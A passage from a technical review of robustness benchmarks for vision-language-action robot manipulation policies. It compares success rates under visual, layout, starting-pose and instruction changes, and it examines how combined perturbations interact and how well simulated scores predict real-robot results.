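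### Colosseum V2 and the role of pretraining

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured similar effects on a different set of tasks. The benchmark has 16 simulated tasks for one arm and 12 for two, ranging from lifting a cube to plugging in a charger. It includes 19 changes, 11 of them visual: the colour or texture of the objects, table and background, the colour of the light, added distractor objects and the position of the camera. Each task has 200 rollouts per condition. The researchers also repeated a few tasks on a physical arm.

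The study compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a much smaller policy trained from scratch. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes, with separate versions for one and two arms.

| Policy | Arms | Success in unchanged scenes (%) | Average drop under visual changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | one | 29.2 | 28.6 |
| π0.5 | one | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| ACT | two | 44.5 | 29.1 |
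| π0.5 | two | 12.6 | 9.9 |

ACT outperformed π0.5 in unchanged scenes but lost about three times as many points under visual changes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains much of the difference. π0.5 was pretrained on a large collection of web images and text, as well as robot data. A network trained on images of mugs in thousands of kitchens has to learn features that identify a mug under different lighting and against different backgrounds. ACT was trained on each object only in the benchmark's unchanged scenes, where it could rely on a particular colour or background to identify the object.

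Other results suggest that visual pretraining can help even without robot data. Five of the policies that Deng and colleagues tested were pretrained only on images, video or text, and all five scored at least 95% under new lighting. But pretraining does not guarantee robustness. The original OpenVLA uses a large pretrained vision network and was trained on more than 900,000 robot demonstrations, but its success rate under new lighting in LIBERO-Plus was 4.4%.

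The drops in the Colosseum V2 comparison are absolute, so a policy that rarely succeeds can show only a small drop. Morgan and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging drops only over tasks with at least 10% success in unchanged scenes. The success rates in the table cover all tasks, however, so dividing the drop by the success rate does not give the relative drop.

The two policies differ in more than pretraining. π0.5's vision network has about 400 million parameters and ACT's about 11 million, so size alone might account for some of the robustness. ACT also processed more examples when training on the benchmark, with 256 at each step compared with 4 for π0.5. Over all steps, the one-arm version of ACT processed about 33 million examples and that of π0.5 about 2 million. For two arms, ACT processed about 59 million and π0.5 about 1 million.

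π0.5 may therefore have had too little training to master the tasks, which would help explain its low scores in unchanged scenes. The shorter training may also have preserved more of what it had learned before, and so made it less sensitive to new colours and lighting. Morgan and colleagues note that these settings are standard for each kind of policy, so the comparison reflects how developers usually train them. To isolate the effect of pretraining, an experimenter would have to train the same network twice on the same demonstrations, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, with all other settings equal.

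## Moved objects and memorised movements

A policy can ignore a new tablecloth or lamp and still succeed, but it must change its movement when the mug has moved.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates changes to a policy's inputs from changes to the outputs it must produce. A policy that replays a recorded path can succeed with any texture or lighting if the object hasn't moved, so high scores under new textures and lighting are no evidence that a policy locates the object it picks up.

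### Distractors, displaced targets and starting poses

In the layout category of LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues make two kinds of change. They either add objects that the task does not need, from a set of 416, or move and turn the target object while preserving any relation that identifies it, such as being next to the cookie box.

Adding objects had very little effect on π0, π0-fast, UniVLA and two other policies, but moving the targets sharply lowered their success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies may have learned where the targets usually are rather than how to recognise them. The overall layout score averages the two kinds of change, so it understates the harm from moving the targets.

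A third test leaves the objects in place and changes the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, the simulator's usual unit. If a joint is half a metre from the gripper, turning it by 0.1 radians shifts the gripper 5 centimetres, and turning it by 0.5 radians shifts the gripper about 25. Policies such as OpenVLA output displacements, so a policy that replayed its usual displacements would miss the target by roughly the initial shift.

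These are percentage success rates on the benchmark's candidate tasks:

| Policy | Unchanged | New starting pose | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

With a new starting pose, UniVLA scored 50.3%, the highest of the ten policies. The wrist camera gave no advantage here, although it had helped a lot when the external camera moved.

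π0's fall from 94.2% to 6.6% probably overstates its sensitivity to the starting pose. The stray instruction text that caused most of its loss on the camera tasks is present in these tasks too. OpenVLA-OFT was much less sensitive to that text, so its 60-point drop is better evidence that new starting poses do serious harm.

Fei and colleagues made the training set for LIBERO-Plus by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. This works for new textures, cameras and distractors because the old movement is still correct. They left out displaced targets, which need new movements, because automatically generated movements were not reliable enough. The set has no new starting poses either. Training on it raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.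 *StairVLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another policy, Libra-VLA, whose success rate rose from 68.9% to 94.5% with a moved camera but fell from 48.8% to 41.8% with a new starting pose.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in October 2025 to find out how much of the high LIBERO scores came from memorisation. The benchmark can change the objects' appearance (colour, texture or size), their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task. In the position test, objects swap places. In the new-task test, the scene looks as it did in training, but the instruction and success condition belong to a different task.

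The researchers ran π0, π0.5 and a policy they call OpenVLA, with 50 rollouts per task. All three scored above 90% in unchanged scenes. OpenVLA itself averages only 76.5%, so the third policy was probably OpenVLA-OFT. These are the percentage success rates of the other two in one of the four suites:

| Policy | Unchanged | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | New surroundings | Moved objects | New task |
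|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 73 | 17 | 1 |

Both policies kept most of their success when the old movement was still correct, although new surroundings considerably reduced π0's success. Both almost always failed the new tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts with moved objects, and the other two policies never succeeded.

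In Zhou and colleagues' results, π0.5 averaged 95.8% across the four suites with reworded instructions. This contradicts their statement that the policies are severely sensitive to even minimal rewording.

A separate test moved an object by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 dropped to zero at about 0.4. The units are probably metres, as is usual in the simulator, which would make these distances 20 and 40 centimetres.

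Evidence that policies repeat memorised movements comes from individual rollouts. In one task, the robot must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm followed nearly the same path and grasped the can. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters did not noticeably change the path. In another scene, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined them.

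These examples are hard to explain if the policy checks for the named object before reaching for it, but they are illustrations and do not show how often a failed rollout repeats a trained path.

### Other explanations for the failures

A model that only replayed memorised movements would fail once the object moved by more than the few centimetres of clearance in the gripper. If the units in LIBERO-PRO are metres, π0 and π0.5 still succeeded sometimes when objects moved much further than that, so they must partly adjust their movements to the scene. π0.5's 38% success rate in LIBERO-Goal also suggests some adjustment, because a replayed movement would often take the gripper to the wrong object after a swap.

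A policy can also choose the right object and then fail to pick it up. Across 50 simulated tasks, *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that policies in unfamiliar scenes often showed coherent intentions but could not carry them out precisely. A gripper that reaches the moved mug but knocks it over scores zero, as does one that grasps at the mug's old position. To distinguish these failures, an experimenter has to record which object the gripper approached as well as whether the task succeeded.

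Poor localisation may also contribute. *RageVLA* (2026) tests a small policy that receives a list of objects with their positions. Changing the listed positions changed the policy's behaviour even in LIBERO's original layouts, which is direct evidence that it used the list. As objects moved further from their usual places, the policy's success fell far more slowly than π0.5's.

The policy w²VLA adapted poorly to new layouts even with a perfect map of the relevant objects. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to the part of the network that produces movements, which could not adapt its paths to object placements outside its training distribution.

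Performance also depends on the training data. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) reports that π0.5, after training on a collection of 69 tasks, scored 47.0% with moved objects and 37.3% on new tasks. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged 20.8% and 0.75%. The architecture can therefore do considerably better than the first results suggested. Some of the gain may come from differences in how the two groups ran the benchmark, because the 2026 paper also reports 32.2% for π0 on new tasks, where Zhou and colleagues found almost no successes.

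These policies seem to adjust their movements within a narrow range around the demonstrations. Outside that range, they may repeat a familiar path or produce a new one that is too inaccurate. Strict memorisation, where an arm repeats a fixed path regardless of the scene, is a less well-supported account because it is too simple to explain all the failures.

### When a small loss is a warning sign

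Policies also do worse when their instructions are reworded. LIBERO-Plus adds irrelevant context, replaces names with descriptions (a plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food") or makes the goal less direct. Rewording lowered success by an average of 25.3 points across the ten policies, a smaller drop than most other changes caused, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points.

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for such small losses. The policies might handle varied language well, rely on a few keywords, or make little use of the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely, because success hardly fell even when descriptions replaced the usual names.

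Behaviour cloning gives a policy no reason to use the instruction if the scene already reveals the task. Suppose every training scene comes with only one instruction. The instruction *l* then adds nothing to the image *o*, and for any action *a*

P(*a* | *o*, *l*) = P(*a* | *o*).

A network that ignores the instruction *l* can reach the same training error as one that uses it. *LangForce* (2026) found a related problem even in LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene can be paired with several instructions. After standard training, a network was overconfident when predicting the instruction's key nouns from the image alone.

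To test whether policies use language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO-Object and fell significantly only on LIBERO-Long.

They then changed the target object to another one from the same scene, in both the instruction and the success condition. The policies they tested almost always failed. In one rollout, the target was the butter, but the arm put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. In another, the target was the tomato sauce, but the arm took the butter.

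A comparison of two idealised policies shows why it takes more than rewording to detect the problem:

| Test | Policy that ignores the instruction | Policy that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | no loss | no loss or a small one |
| Blank instruction | no loss | success falls to the level of guessing |
| Different target in the same scene | almost always fails | small loss |

The two policies can score the same on reworded instructions. A small drop in performance on these is a good sign only if the policy also changes its behaviour when the instruction names a different target.

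How much policies depend on language varies between suites. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and measured these success rates:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 | 26.3 |
| π0.5 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 | 46.9 |

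The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share the same objects and layout, so a policy without a useful instruction can only guess which task is intended and would succeed about 10% of the time at best. Both policies did little or no better than that. In the other suites, the scene makes the intended task easier to infer, and π0.5 still completed almost three quarters of the LIBERO-Long tasks.

OpenVLA-OFT also seems to use language more in LIBERO-Goal. With reworded instructions, it scored 53.2% there and between 80.5% and 99.0% in the other suites. This result is hard to reconcile with the blank-instruction test, in which performance on LIBERO-Goal did not fall significantly. The claim by Fei and colleagues that policies tend to ignore instructions completely is therefore too broad. It fits LIBERO-Object much better than LIBERO-Goal, and it fits π0 badly, since a few stray words in the instruction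 made that policy fail most of the camera tasks.

### Pose and language changes in Colosseum V2

In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, removed it, replaced it with random English words or took it from another task. ACT, the smaller policy trained from scratch, lost almost no performance in any of the four tests, and the researchers suggest that it ignores the instruction. Its training data paired each task with its own scene, so it could usually infer the task from the images.

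π0.5 reacted strongly. On the two-arm tasks, its success fell by 63.6% of the original rate with paraphrases, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with another task's instruction and 91.2% with random words. Morgan and colleagues read the sequence as growing damage from ever less familiar text.

However, the drop in score when a policy was given another task's instruction may not be a fault. ACT kept its score in that test, so the scoring must still have checked the original task, and a policy that followed the new instruction would have failed. The drop with paraphrased instructions is a weakness, because the goal stayed the same.

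Colosseum V2 also randomises the objects' starting poses, which reduced success more than the other physical changes did. Making the object larger often had no effect or even helped, since a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. The average decreases with randomised poses were:

| Policy | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21.8 | 40.9 |
| π0.5 | 12.9 | 51.4 |

It is unclear whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original success rate. The text describes the physical results as relative decreases, but the caption of the matching figure calls the changes unnormalised. For π0.5 with two arms, a relative decrease is much more likely. The model averaged 12.6% success over the 12 two-arm tasks in unchanged scenes, and only tasks with at least 10% success counted towards the mean drop. A mean drop of 51.4 percentage points would therefore be possible only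 if no more than two tasks counted. If the drop is relative, π0.5 lost about half of its few successes.

Morgan and colleagues suggest that performance drops more on two-arm tasks because the policy must coordinate more movements. The two-arm policies also output joint angles instead of gripper poses, which may make it harder to adjust to a moved object. The comparison does not separate these two possible causes.

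### Results from 2026

Moved objects and new tasks were still difficult for VLAs in 2026. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduced LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark with separate tests for conditions within the training distribution, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. The best policy tested, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. The paper identifies two main kinds of failure: unstable perception and a breakdown in the link between what the policy perceives and what it does.

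In September 2026, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reported a corrected version of the LIBERO-PRO evaluation. On LIBERO-Object, the released version of π0.5 scored 18.2% and 11.0% on the two tests that require a new movement, and at least 94% on the others. GR00T-N1.7 scored 0.0% and 9.0% on the same two tests, and at least 86% on the others. The original finding therefore still holds after the correction, and it also holds for a policy with a different architecture.

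On LIBERO-Plus, newer policies handle starting poses better than OpenVLA-OFT did, though they still fail often. These are success rates on the final benchmark tasks, for policies not trained on the altered scenes:

| Policy | New starting pose | New layout | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| Libra-VLA (2026) | 48.8 | 77.5 | 92.7 |
| APT (2026) | 63.1 | 80.1 | 77.6 |

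*APT* (2026) reports 96.1% in unchanged scenes, so the policy still loses 33 points when given a new starting pose. The layout scores have barely risen, and they are a poor measure of progress on displaced targets because they include the easier distractor tasks.

The largest improvement on LIBERO-PRO comes from a different kind of system. Tang and colleagues compared the LIBERO-only version of their reasoning model with published results for π0.5, averaged over the four suites:

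| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Restyled objects | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| New task | 0.75 | 57.4 |

π0.5 is better whenever the movement from the demonstrations still works. The reasoning model loses about 17 points when objects swap places or the task changes, but it also loses 14 when objects merely look different. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitation ties π0.5 to the movements in its demonstrations, while their model works out what to do from the scene and the instruction. The two systems also differ in size, pretraining and the kind of movement they output, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or reasoning.

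The reasoning model still does poorly from new starting poses. On LIBERO-Plus, they reduce its success rate by 36.5 points to about 38%, well below APT's. The model had no demonstrated path to memorise, so something else must have caused the drop, but the results do not show what.

Its success also depends on long reasoning before each move. At low reasoning effort, it completed only 21.9% of the unchanged LIBERO tasks. At the effort used in training, each round of reasoning took about 4.3 seconds on a single high-end NVIDIA graphics processor. If someone moves a mug during that time, it may no longer be where the model plans to grasp it.

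## Several changes at once

A robot that moves from a laboratory bench to a kitchen encounters a new table, different lamps, unfamiliar clutter and probably a slightly different camera position, all at once. Most robustness tests change only one of these. Their results can help predict performance in the kitchen only if the losses from the individual changes combine in a predictable way.

### Predicting joint success from single changes

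Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts in unchanged scenes, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with blurred images. Blur alone reduces the success rate to five sixths of its original value (75/90). If the two changes act independently, blur also reduces the 60% success rate with a moved camera to five sixths of its value, so the policy should succeed in 50% of rollouts with both changes.

Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with no change, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second change, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. The prediction is then

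*s*₁₁ = *s*₁₀*s*₀₁ / *s*₀₀.

Fei and colleagues measure departures from this prediction with a covariance. Imagine running equal numbers of rollouts in all four conditions and keeping only the successful ones. If *S* is the sum of the four success rates, a share *s*₁₁/*S* of these successes had both changes, (*s*₁₀ + *s*₁₁)/*S* had the first change and (*s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)/*S* had the second. The covariance is the share with both changes minus the product of the other two shares:

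Δ = *s*₁₁/*S* − (*s*₁₀ + *s*₁₁)(*s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)/*S*²

Over the common denominator *S*², the numerator is *s*₁₁*S* − (*s*₁₀ + *s*₁₁)(*s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁). Multiplying this out cancels most of the terms and leaves

Δ = (*s*₀₀*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / *S*².

The covariance is therefore negative exactly when joint success falls below *s*₁₀*s*₀₁/*s*₀₀. A negative value means the two changes together reduce success more than they would if their effects were independent.

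### Pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of change, alone and in all 15 pairs, using 2,000 rollouts per condition. In their main results, the policy succeeds in 97.1% of rollouts in unchanged scenes, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with image noise. If the camera and noise changes each reduced success by the same proportion together as they do alone, the success rate with both would be 0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971, or about 47%. The measured rate was 36.7%, about 10 points lower.

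About half of that gap comes from mismatched baselines. In the experiment on pairs, the policy succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts with the camera change alone and 71.5% with noise alone. These rates predict 42.2% success with both changes, so the corrected shortfall is 5.5 points. This prediction assumes a 97.1% success rate without changes. The paper doesn't report that rate for this experiment, but 97.1% closely reproduces the published test statistics for this pair.

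The same calculation for six of the pairs gives these percentages:

| Changes | Predicted | Measured | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.70 | 12.9 |
| Background and noise | 63.1 | 51.05 | 12.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 48.4 | 39.65 | 8.8 |
| Camera and noise | 42.2 | 36.70 | 5.5 |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1 | 19.05 | 4.0 |
| Lighting and starting pose | 33.1 | 29.65 | 3.4 |

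All 15 pairs fell short of the prediction, by an average of 6.6 points. Fei and colleagues found the shortfall statistically significant in 12 of them, and the other three all involve lighting.

Differences in difficulty between tasks would normally raise success under combined changes above the formula's prediction. If half the tasks failed under either change and the other half never failed, the policy would succeed in 50% of tasks under each change alone and under both together, but the formula would predict 25% for both. The shortfalls appeared despite any such overlap in which tasks failed.

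Adding up the losses in percentage points predicts a larger drop than the formula does. OpenVLA-OFT loses 39.8 points when the camera is moved and 25.6 when noise is added, a total of 65.4, but it loses 60.4 when both changes are made together. For 7 of the 15 pairs of changes, the actual loss is larger than even this sum. A new background and a moved camera lead to separate losses of 11.4 and 39.8 points, a total of 51.2, but a combined loss of 59.4.

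Fei and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to entangled features inside the network, though they did not examine those features. Limited tolerance for error would also produce such shortfalls. If a gripper has 10 millimetres of clearance and each of two changes shifts its aim by 6 millimetres in the same direction, the robot succeeds with either change alone but fails with both. Background and camera changes may combine so badly because they leave the robot without an unaltered view to fall back on. With the external camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT probably depends more on its wrist camera, and a new table texture alters the wrist camera's view too.

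Small losses compound quickly even when the changes don't interact. For all six changes together, the formula predicts a success rate of about 9% for OpenVLA-OFT, although the policy succeeds in more than 70% of rollouts under each of four of the six changes alone. The measured pairs suggest that the real rate would be even lower. All these results come from one policy released in 2025, and newer VLAs may handle combined changes better or worse.

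### The original COLOSSEUM

An older benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), tested changes one at a time and all at once, but no combinations in between. It tested five manipulation systems on 20 simulated tasks and varied 14 factors, including the colour, texture and size of objects, the table and walls, the lighting, the camera position, distractor objects, and the friction and mass of objects. Four of the systems learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes. They choose a few key gripper poses for each task instead of a continuous series of small movements, and none of them is a VLA.

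The systems lost 30% to 50% of their success when a single factor changed and at least 75% when all applicable factors changed together, according to the paper's summary. Distractors and changes to the target object's colour and the lighting reduced success the most. The success rate of PerAct, which converts depth images into a three-dimensional grid of coloured cells, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

A large drop in performance when several changes are made at once does not by itself show that the changes interact. PerAct kept about 19% of its original success rate with the changes combined, but fourteen independent factors that each removed only 11% of the remaining successes would produce about the same drop.

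Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct with all the changes applied at once. Its success rate in such scenes rose by 21.1 points to 27.5%, still 7 points below its success rate in unchanged scenes. They conclude that the changes make the tasks harder. The training set may also have been too small, since the same 100 demonstrations per task had to cover a much wider range of scenes.

The camera results differ from those of most VLAs. PerAct and RVT, which both use depth, were robust to camera moves because they reconstruct the scene in three dimensions before choosing a movement. The moves were also small, at most about 10 centimetres along each axis and 3 degrees of rotation, but they still reduced the performance of the two systems that used only colour images.

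The fifth system, VoxPoser, is an early system that resembles today's frontier agents. A language model writes code that marks where the gripper should and should not go, and the system needs no training on the tasks. VoxPoser did well on only two tasks. On one of them, sliding a block to a target, the changes reduced its success by an average of just 3.2%. The researchers had labelled the objects by hand, which probably removed part of the perception problem.

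### Graded difficulty in LIBERO-X

*LIBERO-X*, a paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the 2026 robotics conference RSS, adds changes one kind at a time and keeps the earlier ones. Level 1 moves objects slightly from their training positions, and level 2 moves them further. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with a distractor, and adds irrelevant objects. Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes, and introduces lookalikes and unfamiliar targets. Level 5 also rewords the instruction.

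The researchers fine-tuned five policies on 2,520 new human demonstrations, which cover 600 tasks in 100 scenes. These are the percentage success rates:

| Level | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 43.3 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 21.9 | 17.6 | 29.6 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 18.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 24.1 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
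| 5 | 18.0 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

The average success rate falls by 9.8, 12.7, 5.5 and 3.3 points from one level to the next. The last drop, which Wang and colleagues call modest, came when few successes remained to lose. The four drops are 25%, 43%, 32% and 28% of the success rate at the previous level. Rewording the instruction therefore removed a slightly larger share of successes than moving the objects further did.

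Rearranging the scene reduced performance the most by either measure, consistent with other evidence that VLAs adapt poorly to moved objects. At level 4, unfamiliar targets were much harder than lookalikes. π0.5 succeeded in 7.2% of rollouts with unfamiliar targets and 28.9% with lookalikes, and no other policy exceeded 2.1% with unfamiliar targets.

Because each level keeps the earlier changes, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of a new change from its interaction with the earlier ones. Rewording the instructions might reduce performance much less in a familiar scene. Measuring the interaction would require a test with reworded instructions and no other changes.

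The scores also depend on a strict time limit of 1.1 times the average human completion time. Longer limits raised success until they reached about 1.3 times the human average, so some attempts failed only because they were slow. A policy that misses a grasp and tries again can easily run out of time.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 demonstrations from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 0.9% of rollouts at level 1, compared with 29.0% for the version trained on their own, much smaller dataset. They conclude that varied movements matter more than the quantity of data. But their dataset also contains scenes and tasks much closer to those in the test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied movements.

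### Randomised scenes in RoboDojo

RoboDojo, released in July 2026, changes the whole scene at once. Its simulated part has 42 tasks for a two-armed robot: 12 test generalisation, 8 precision, 8 long sequences of steps, 6 memory, and 8 the ability to apply learned skills to new instructions. For the generalisation tasks, Chen and colleagues run half the rollouts in standard scenes and half in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting and clutter (up to 25 objects). The objects the robot must handle also vary.

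Demonstrations of the generalisation tasks show only standard scenes. The training set of 3,500 demonstrations also includes 100 of simple pick-and-place movements in randomised scenes. Policies can therefore learn something about varied surroundings, but not from demonstrations of the tested tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 policies, none of them a frontier agent. The numbers below are progress scores out of 100.

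| Policy | Standard scenes | Random scenes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 92.9% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67.2% |
| π0.5 | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72.2% |
| X-VLA | 17.92 | 3.04 | 83.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 13.81 | 1.05 | 92.4% |
| X-WAM | 11.24 | 3.54 | 68.5% |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and π0.5 score almost equally in standard scenes, but π0.5 scores nearly four times as high in random ones. A developer who used only the standard test to choose between them would miss this difference. Spatial Forcing, which adds training in three-dimensional structure to π0.5, scores slightly higher in both settings. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that better spatial understanding helps, but a gain of about one point in random scenes is weak evidence.

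Single-change results from another benchmark would not have predicted these losses. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 lost 0.8 points under new lighting and 1.7 with new backgrounds, so the formula for independent changes predicts a joint loss of about 2.5 points. In RoboDojo, the model lost 15 points from a much lower starting score. Interaction between the changes may explain part of the difference, but RoboDojo also has harder tasks, denser clutter and different target objects. Chen and colleagues did not test each change alone, so these causes cannot be separated using their scores.

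People can do these tasks. Three expert teleoperators, who controlled the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment, averaged a 76.0% success rate across the five groups of tasks, compared with 8.8% for the best policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. On the generalisation tasks, the experts succeeded in 87.8% of attempts and the best policy in 9.3%. The experts had helped record the training data and each had more than 1,000 hours of practice, so they represent a high standard. Without separate human scores for random scenes, it is unclear how much the clutter itself adds to the difficulty.

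### Relative drops near zero

In RoboDojo's results, OpenVLA-OFT has a relative drop of −100% because its score doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06 out of 100, when the scenes were randomised. Most policies had 900 rollouts in each setting. Over that many rollouts, a score of 0.03 is equivalent to completing about a quarter of one task in total, and 0.06 to about half of one, so a single lucky grasp could account for the difference.

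RDT-1B's score falls from 0.82 in standard scenes to 0.29 in random ones, a relative drop of 64.6%. That is smaller than Spatial Forcing's relative drop, so RDT-1B would look more robust in a ranking by this measure. ACT's score falls from 1.37 to zero, a relative drop of 100%.

Absolute drops are no more useful for such weak policies. ACT, for example, loses only 1.4 points, while π0.5 loses 15.1. Only nine of the 30 policies score at least 10 in standard scenes, and those nine lose 67% to 96% of that score.

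## Whether a simulated score predicts a real one

Most large robustness tests run in simulators. Their results help someone with a physical robot only if simulated performance carries information about real performance.

### Levels, rankings and effects

A simulator can accurately predict a policy's success rate, so that a policy scoring 60% in simulation also succeeds in about 60% of real trials. It can also predict which policy will do best on the robot, and how the others will rank, even if every simulated score is 20 points too high. Or it can predict the relative effect of a change in conditions. For example, a new lamp might halve the success rate both in simulation, from 80% to 40%, and on the robot, from 60% to 30%, even though the simulated rates are too high.

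An engineer deciding whether a robot is reliable enough for a warehouse needs a simulation that predicts its real success rate. Choosing between two policies only requires the simulation to rank them correctly, and deciding whether to pay for better lamps requires it to predict how lighting affects performance.

Researchers usually summarise the match between simulated scores *S* and real scores *R* with the Pearson correlation,

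*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √(Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²),

where the bars mark averages over the policies. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Adding 20 points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves *r* unchanged, so a high correlation is no evidence that simulated success rates are right.

For rankings, Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) with their benchmark SIMPLER. For each policy, it takes all the pairs that simulation puts in the wrong order and finds the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps over the *N* policies:

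MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| · 1[simulation misorders *i* and *j*]

The last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 60%, 50% and 20% of real trials and in 40%, 45% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation between the real and simulated scores is about 0.93. The only ranking error is that the simulator places B above A, although A's real score is 10 points higher. The largest violation is 10 points for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV, which is the average of the three, is 6.7 points. Papers usually write this as 0.067. A developer who relied on the simulator would choose B and lose 10 points of real success.

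The correlation is high in this example mainly because C scores poorly in both environments. With only A and B, it would be −1. Including a very weak policy can therefore make a simulator look more useful for choosing among good policies than it is. MMRV can make a simulator look accurate even when it reverses the whole order of the policies. If all the real scores lie within 2 points of each other, MMRV cannot exceed 0.02.

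### SIMPLER's correlations

SIMPLER made such comparisons common in 2024. On one of its two set-ups, with simulated images matched to the real ones, Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.976 for picking up a can (MMRV 0.031), 0.855 for moving one object near another (MMRV 0.111) and 0.942 for opening and closing drawers (MMRV 0.027). The policies ranged from an early checkpoint that rarely succeeded to fully trained models, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely.

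A later re-test found that SIMPLER's ranking of policies agreed only weakly with the real one. The re-test, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, used five policies, three simulators and 1,115 new real rollouts (*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, 2026, cited in Hickok, *SO-101 Bench*, 2026). Hickok concludes that a simulator's predictions hold for the policies and set-up they were checked on, but may not hold for others.

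The quality of the simulated scene also matters. Hickok cites *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), in which the correlation was 0.90 with purpose-built objects and scenes and 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Each version had only ten data points, but the gap is large.

### The hardware test of Colosseum V2

Few studies check whether a simulator correctly predicts the effect of a perturbation. Morgan and colleagues checked this for Colosseum V2 by rebuilding five of its one-arm tasks on a physical robot. They trained one ACT policy, a small type of model first published in 2023, on 60 demonstrations per task. They tested it in the original scene and under six changes: a larger object, a recoloured object, a new table colour, a new background colour, coloured light and a missing instruction. Each of the 35 combinations of task and condition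 had 20 real trials, for a total of 700.

A straight line through the 35 pairs of success rates gives

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1.

On the fitted line, a task with 20% real success would score about 32% in simulation, and one with 80% would score about 84%. The simulator therefore overestimates success on average, and by more on tasks where the robot succeeds less often. The line accounts for only about half of the variation in simulated scores (R² = 0.49, or a correlation of 0.70), so it predicts individual scores poorly.

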